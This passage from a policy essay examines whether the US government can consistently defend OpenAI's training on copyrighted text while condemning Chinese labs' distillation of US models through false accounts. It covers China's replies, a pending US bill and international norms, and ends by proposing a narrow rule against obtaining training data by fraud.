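Of the six principles, consent would cost AI companies the most. It would also cost many people who work on AI, and Loakman and Lin note that practitioners' high pay may give them a conflict of interest. Even so, most of the practitioners they surveyed opposed training without explicit consent. Anyone who applies that standard to every source also has to oppose case 7.

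The US government's position fits none of these combinations as it stands. Klaassen quotes the Justice Department's argument that having to license everything would "render [the] training of AI models impermissible", and its warning that this would help foreign adversaries. About a week later, US agencies condemned Chinese distillation. The government can object to false accounts and still defend OpenAI's scraping, because both positions fit the principle of honest access. But its broader complaint, that China is taking the benefit of American work, is inconsistent with that defense, since OpenAI also takes the benefit of other people's work.

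The Justice Department could reply that every language model needs human writing, while distillation is optional. That is true, and necessity usually does excuse taking something without permission. But the taker still has to pay for it. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm, for example, owes the owner for the food. So necessity could justify the government's position only if the government supported some payment to writers.

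An AI company is also inconsistent if it scrapes sites that refuse permission but calls the paying customer in case 7 a thief. A critic is inconsistent if they say that novelists keep a claim on Claude's answers but see nothing wrong with Moonshot training on those answers without asking the novelists. An American developer that calls Chinese models stolen while training on their outputs can be consistent only if it believes that permission from the latest holder is enough. That principle would also allow training on a pirated book if whoever had a copy was willing to share it.

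## How inconsistency affects international rules on AI conduct

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department told a New York court that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use, and gave national security as one reason. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of US models, also citing national security. The US government also wants other countries to treat such distillation as theft. Those countries may ask why US companies can train on the world's writing without permission.

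### The brief for OpenAI

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) supports OpenAI against the New York Times. The government isn't a party to the case, but a federal statute lets it tell any US court about its interests without the judge's permission. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this appears to be the government's first brief in the AI copyright lawsuits, and the judge doesn't have to follow it.

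The department divides building and running a chatbot into collecting text, training on it and answering users. It argues that a court must judge each use separately, and it defends only the training. A newspaper article informs or entertains readers, while the copies made in training teach a model patterns in language, so their purpose is different. Nobody outside the company reads those copies, so they can't replace the article in the market. The finished model may help people write competing articles, but the department argues that copyright protects a writer's words, not their share of readers.

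The department gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If competition from a writer who had learned from his work counted as harm, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for every book she published.

The department also argues on policy grounds that a legal rule holding back US developers would give a "competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered", because AI can analyse intelligence and recommend missile targets. It argues that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which could afford them, and the newspapers with the biggest archives, which would collect them. In a footnote, it takes no position on whether licensing is feasible and says only that paying would put US companies behind rivals in countries that don't consistently respect US intellectual property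 law.

The Times disputes that training is transformative, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Times also says the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two California cases OpenAI relies on, did not show that the models' answers competed with their books.

The law professor Sag agrees with most of the department's reasoning but thinks it separates training from the model's answers too strictly. If a company trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels and the model reliably wrote near copies of them, those copies would be evidence about the purpose of the training. Sag would be surprised if a court cited the national interest as its reason for interpreting copyright law a particular way, though he suspects it might quietly influence judges.

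### Whether Washington can hold both positions

Klaassen writes in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that the government "can't have it both ways". She says the brief defends AI companies' right to "appropriate and reuse your work", while the agencies attack Chinese laboratories that reuse the work of US companies.

One of Klaassen's quotations makes the brief sound more extreme than it is. She quotes the department as warning that mandatory licensing would "render [the] training of AI models impermissible". In the brief, the sentence continues "without licensing", so the department was describing what copyright liability means rather than predicting the end of American AI. But Klaassen's criticism doesn't depend on how burdensome licensing would be.

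The charge of inconsistency is strongest against the complaint that China profits from American work. A laboratory in Beijing that trains a model on Claude's answers is doing roughly what Didion did when she typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. On the department's reasoning, the laboratory would owe Anthropic nothing for competing with Claude. Anthropic's claim is also weaker than Hemingway's would have been, because he had a copyright in his stories and Anthropic has none in Claude's answers. The important difference is that Didion didn't lie about who she was to get the stories.

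Other governments could easily use the security argument too. The department accepts that foreign adversaries want AI for the same military purposes. If the United States may interpret copyright law permissively because its security depends on AI, then China, India or France may do the same, and may apply the argument to American terms of service as well as American novels.

The best defence of holding both positions is that they concern different acts. The department defends training but takes no position on how the companies collected their text. The agencies accept distillation as a technique but condemn unauthorized access. A US official can therefore say that anyone may learn from a text as long as they don't get it by fraud.

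Fedasiuk argues that authors could sue Anthropic in a US court, while no court will make Moonshot pay. This argument is less persuasive outside the United States. A Kenyan novelist whose book was never registered with the US Copyright Office got nothing from Anthropic's settlement, even if Anthropic had downloaded it.

US officials also don't keep to the fraud argument. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models", according to ABC News, but didn't mention fraud. The agencies also listed methods that the Chinese companies used, including buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Sharing a subscription may break the terms of service, but it doesn't necessarily involve a false name.

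The US government could remove the conflict by being strict about copyright both at home and with China. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposes a blanket fair-use permission in the US and wants the government to raise Chinese copyright violations in talks with Beijing. It notes that ByteDance delayed the global launch of its video generator, Seedance, after a handful of Hollywood studios threatened legal action. Since the brief, however, US diplomats would find it hard to object to ByteDance training on films, though they could still object to videos that copy the films.

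A 2025 article in Just Security made the opposite case, arguing that strict copyright enforcement would damage the United States in its competition with China because only the US would pay attention to the rulings. If that is right, the US has a practical reason to be lenient towards its own companies, but no similar reason to expect Beijing to be strict with Chinese ones.

### China's replies

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a "clear double standard". The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said China would take countermeasures if the US used it as a pretext to suppress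 Chinese companies.

The foreign ministry also told the US not to make unfounded accusations. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington had called similar White House accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare.

The commerce ministry spends much of its reply defending distillation, which Chen and Li themselves note the agencies' advisory recognised as legitimate. The agencies accused Chinese companies of using unauthorized access, and the ministry answered that charge only with a denial. It fairly objects that the agencies published their accusations without supporting evidence.

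The ministry's claim of a double standard relies partly on what US companies do. In July it said that many of them had distilled Chinese models, and China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) made the same accusation in an editorial headline. US developers have trained on Chinese models' answers, but DeepSeek's terms permit this, as do the licences of many of Alibaba's and Moonshot's open-weight models. To show a double standard about fraud, the ministry would need an example of a US company that had lied to a Chinese one.

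*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (Fudan University, 2026) gives the fullest Chinese response. It points out that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were trained on output from OpenAI's models and that nobody called this theft. It also cites Anthropic's settlement with authors. These examples are effective against the charge of free-riding, but the Stanford and Berkeley researchers worked openly rather than through false accounts.

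The scholars also treat Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as an American company distilling a Chinese model, although Cursor built on Kimi's parameters with Moonshot's permission. The example still contradicts the claim that only Chinese companies build on foreign models.

The scholars argue that distillation can't explain China's progress, and list Chinese advances in model design, such as DeepSeek's more efficient ways of processing long texts. Much of the evidence also indicates that distillation adds little to an already strong model. But the scholars predict that US measures could cause "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data" and suddenly raise the cost of the last stages of training. If so, some Chinese companies rely on US models' answers more than the scholars' main argument implies.

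The technology blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic first accused, objects to a different exaggeration. Many people in Washington had begun to accuse China as a country of distillation, although Anthropic's February report was about three companies. A country accused as a whole has little reason to separate its honest companies from its dishonest ones.

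### What China requires at home

Chinese law is clearer than the ministry's reply about the use of false accounts. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business to use fraud or evade technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and market order. If Anthropic's description of events is accurate, the laboratories did something to Anthropic that this law forbids them to do to Alibaba. The law might also give Anthropic a claim in a Chinese court, which complicates Fedasiuk's argument. However, a US company suing a leading Chinese developer there could reasonably expect to lose.

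Chinese courts have also protected companies from scraping. In 2014 a Beijing court ordered the search company Qihoo 360 to pay its rival Baidu 700,000 yuan in a dispute over copying pages that Baidu's robots.txt file had placed off limits. In 2016 Sina Weibo, a social network, won a case against Maimai, a networking app that had taken its users' data without proper permission. Another Beijing court held in 2025 that copying the structure and parameters of a model belonging to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, was unfair competition. That case was about copying the model itself, not its answers, so it doesn't settle whether distillation is lawful in China.

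China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to use data from lawful sources and respect other people's intellectual property. DeepSeek's researchers nevertheless reported in a 2024 paper that they had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a shadow library. Anthropic and Meta did much the same, so a Chinese official who cites the Anthropic settlement is citing a rule that a leading Chinese company also appears to have broken.

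The licence for Alibaba's first Qwen models banned the use of their answers to improve other large models, and OpenAI now claims the same right. The Chinese and American governments each enforce some restrictions on training data that help their own companies, and excuse those companies when foreigners complain.

### Washington's attempt to make a rule

The US government began asking other countries for support in April 2026. On 24 April, the day after the White House issued its memorandum on distillation, the State Department sent a cable to US embassies and consulates worldwide. Reuters, which saw the cable, reported that the department told diplomats to raise concerns with their host governments about Chinese companies stealing intellectual property from US AI laboratories, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The department also sent a formal message to Beijing.

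Congress has been working on a law with a similar purpose, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the executive branch would have 180 days to determine which "entities of concern" had extracted abilities from US frontier models and who had supplied those entities with networks of false accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress and update the findings every year for three years. It would also have to write a strategy for getting allies to help detect and prevent such campaigns.

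Penalties would come afterwards and be partly optional. A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to add a company to the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze a company's US property. According to Just Security, this discretion is useful because Washington could hold back sanctions if a laboratory stopped its campaign and agreed to checks.

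The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by a wide margin. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. It was apparently not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

The public list would be the most useful part of the bill for persuading other countries. So far, they have mostly had to rely on company statements and an advisory that disclosed little evidence. Just Security, which supports sanctions, admits that the public record doesn't show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation. A detailed official finding could establish this, and could also clear a company that had done nothing wrong.

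But the bill protects only US models, and only from companies linked to certain countries. It would do nothing for Mistral, a French company, if a US rival opened false accounts to take its models' answers. Nor would it apply to xAI, which has admitted partly distilling OpenAI's models. A diplomat could ask the French government to help enforce the bill, but could hardly argue that it protects France.

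Another difficulty is that the meaning of "distillation" keeps changing. Hansen's article defines it as a process that uses false accounts, but engineers also use the word for training a small model on a larger one's answers with permission. Governments can't easily agree to forbid distillation when they define it differently.

Allied governments have said little in public. The clearest sign is that the three agencies that issued the September advisory on distillation were all American. By contrast, agencies from a dozen other countries signed the US warning in August 2025 about Chinese hacking of telecommunications networks. One reason may be that the alleged victims of distillation were US companies, whereas the hackers had broken into networks in many countries. The lack of allied signatures is therefore only weak evidence that allies reject the accusation, and no evidence that they accept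 it.

Some allies also complain about access to US models. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release, and that British officials feared US companies were going along with American protectionism. A government that can't test a model may feel less obliged to help protect it.

The US and China have also not reached any agreement on distillation. The Associated Press expected AI governance to feature in the September talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The US then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account stressed human control of AI. The presidents may have discussed distillation in private, but it was not among the reported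 points of agreement.

The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July, would have been the obvious place to reach countries that are neither US allies nor China. But the General Assembly resolution that created it did not put distillation on the agenda, though it included open-source AI models, human rights and help for poorer countries. The US government has also shown little interest in making rules there. Kratsios, who later issued the White House memorandum on distillation, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies.

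### How hypocrisy weakens a rule

Countries follow many rules that no court enforces, because they expect one another to follow them. Political scientists call such rules norms. Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013) that American power had long depended on these norms and on other countries overlooking it when the US broke them. Allies usually knew about the violations but gained from the system and stayed quiet. Staying quiet became harder after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance, because the allies' own voters now knew too.

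This applies slightly differently to distillation. The US has never hidden how its companies got their text, and it has now defended the training in open court, so there is nothing to leak. But others can easily quote that defence. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026), a post on a blog that opposes expanding copyright, has already recommended the government's arguments to European politicians who want collective licensing.

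Inconsistency would hurt the US most directly in negotiations with countries that want something from US companies. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed that AI developers pay royalties for training on copyrighted works. An American diplomat in Delhi might have to oppose those royalties while asking for India's help against free-riding on American work. India could reasonably ask the US to accept the royalties in exchange for that help. No government is known to have refused the US for this reason, so this harm is a prediction based on the bargaining position.

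Hypocrisy also gives violators an excuse. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested whataboutism, which means answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own misdeeds. In survey experiments, Americans read about the US criticising another country, and some also read a whataboutist reply. The reply reduced support for the US position and for punishing the other country. The effect was larger when the American misdeed was similar and recent, but which country replied made little difference. US rebuttals mostly failed to restore support.

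By those standards, the commerce ministry had excellent material, since the Justice Department's brief was a week old. How similar the cases are depends on the accusation. Training without permission resembles the alleged free-riding, but it is not much like opening thousands of false accounts. The experiments suggest that Washington would lose less support if it accused the laboratories only of fraud. But they measured Americans' opinions, and officials in Brazil or Indonesia may care more about trade than about who has the better argument.

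The third effect is doubt about motives. If the US objects to Chinese companies learning from American models but defends American companies learning from everyone, its rule looks like a way to keep its lead. The Fudan scholars argue that Washington uses security as a reason to exclude competitors. This suspicion gives a neutral government another reason to doubt Anthropic's unverified numbers.

There is also an argument that inconsistent conduct need not weaken a rule. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception confirms the rule. Countries undermine a rule much more by openly saying that it applies to no one. The US claims fair use, which is an exception within copyright, and so still accepts that copyright matters. China denies the accusations about its companies rather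 than claiming that they were entitled to lie. Neither reply rejects the rule against fraud.

### What happened after 2015

The closest precedent is an understanding between the US and China on commercial spying. For years the US had accused China of hacking American companies and passing their secrets to Chinese competitors. China denied it and pointed to American spying after the Snowden leaks, which included evidence that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. The US replied that every country spies for its security, but that it didn't steal secrets to help American businesses.

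Many people found that distinction self-serving, because American businesses had less to gain from stolen Chinese technology. China nevertheless accepted it in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give companies a commercial advantage. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the same principle two months later.

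The security company FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had dropped sharply by 2016. But the decline began in 2014, before the understanding, and may have been partly due to Xi's reorganisation of the army and to US criminal charges against five Chinese officers that year. By late 2018 the US was accusing China of breaking its promise, and charged two hackers who it said had worked with the Chinese security ministry.

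Hypocrisy does not always prevent agreement, since the US got its rule two years after the Snowden leaks. It may have succeeded partly because it said it already followed that rule. It could not credibly have proposed a ban on all spying while running the NSA. The equivalent for AI would be to ask China to accept a rule that already binds American companies.

### The case for enforcement

Those who think states act mainly out of self-interest explain the same events differently. In April 2015 Obama created new powers to impose sanctions for hacking, and in the weeks before the summit American newspapers reported that he was about to use them. In their view, China made the promise to avoid sanctions and broke it when relations soured and the risk became worth taking, and American consistency had little to do with either decision.

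Just Security applies this reasoning to distillation. It argued for penalising the laboratories in an earlier article, and its discussion of the bill argues that companies' own defences can't change the incentives, because the campaigns bring large benefits and cost little. AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) adds that the administration already has several tools for penalising them. The Justice Department's views on fair use probably don't affect a laboratory's decision to open more accounts.

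That seems right about the laboratories, but consistency still matters because the US needs other countries' help with enforcement. Resellers supply the false accounts, and according to Just Security, disrupting resellers outside China will require allied governments to cooperate. The US also can't seize a model that people in a hundred countries have downloaded. Even allies that share Washington's interest in keeping dangerous models from spreading may see less reason to protect OpenAI's profits.

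Sanctions can also hurt the US, which makes the threat of them less credible. Blocking a Chinese developer could disrupt US cloud companies and the many American products built on Chinese open-weight models. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 US start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access to such models. According to Lawfare, the steps announced in April will make some difference but won't stop the distillation, because Chinese laboratories gain too much from it.

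To get Beijing to agree to a rule, Washington probably needs a good threat more than a clean record. But its record has more effect than the threat on which other countries help enforce the rule and whether it lasts once Washington turns to other issues.

### A rule for both sides

The US, China and other countries could urge a rule on one another without contradicting themselves only if it were narrow. It might read: *nobody may obtain training data from a website or a model by lying about who they are or by getting round a block, and no government may knowingly support those who do.* The last part follows the 2015 wording.

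This rule would cover case 8, where a developer uses false accounts to get a rival's answers, whatever the nationality of either company. It would also cover a US crawler that gives a false name to get into a newspaper's site. The Justice Department could support the rule without changing its brief, because the brief doesn't defend how companies collect text. China's competition law already contains much the same rule. It should also suit the EU and Singapore, whose exceptions for training depend on lawful access.

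Countries would find it much harder to agree on a rule that developers must respect every written refusal. Japan generally lets developers train on published text even if the owner objects, and Singapore doesn't let contracts take that freedom away. The US can hardly ask them to treat OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models as an international obligation while it argues that OpenAI doesn't need the New York Times's permission to train on its articles.

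International rules should describe the dishonest act and leave out distillation, because techniques change faster than agreements. Governments had to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals in 2019 to add the novichok nerve agents. The much shorter Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned poisonous gases in general terms and needed no amendment as chemists invented new ones. A rule against using a false name would still apply when techniques change, while a rule against "adversarial distillation" would soon lead to arguments about whether grading a model's answers counts.

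Under the narrow rule, Anthropic would get no international help against a customer that openly buys its models' answers and breaks the contract. A blogger who refuses crawlers in robots.txt would get no help either, nor would an author whose book is in a shadow library. Governments could help the author by adding a ban on taking copies from sources that have no right to share them. Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek have all taken such copies, so the ban would be awkward for both sides and therefore fairly even-handed.

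Beijing's one serious objection is that a rule against getting around blocks would require China to help enforce its own exclusion, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there. It might still agree, because Chinese companies also sell closed models and would gain the same protection. Alibaba, for example, keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. China could also ask for something in return, such as continued chip sales.

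Someone would have to check the facts, because the accuser currently holds the records. The dialogue and incident channel that the US announced in September could be used for this. Anthropic would have to submit its account records to an examiner both governments accept, and Reddit could ask the same examiner to look at the logs of Anthropic's crawler.
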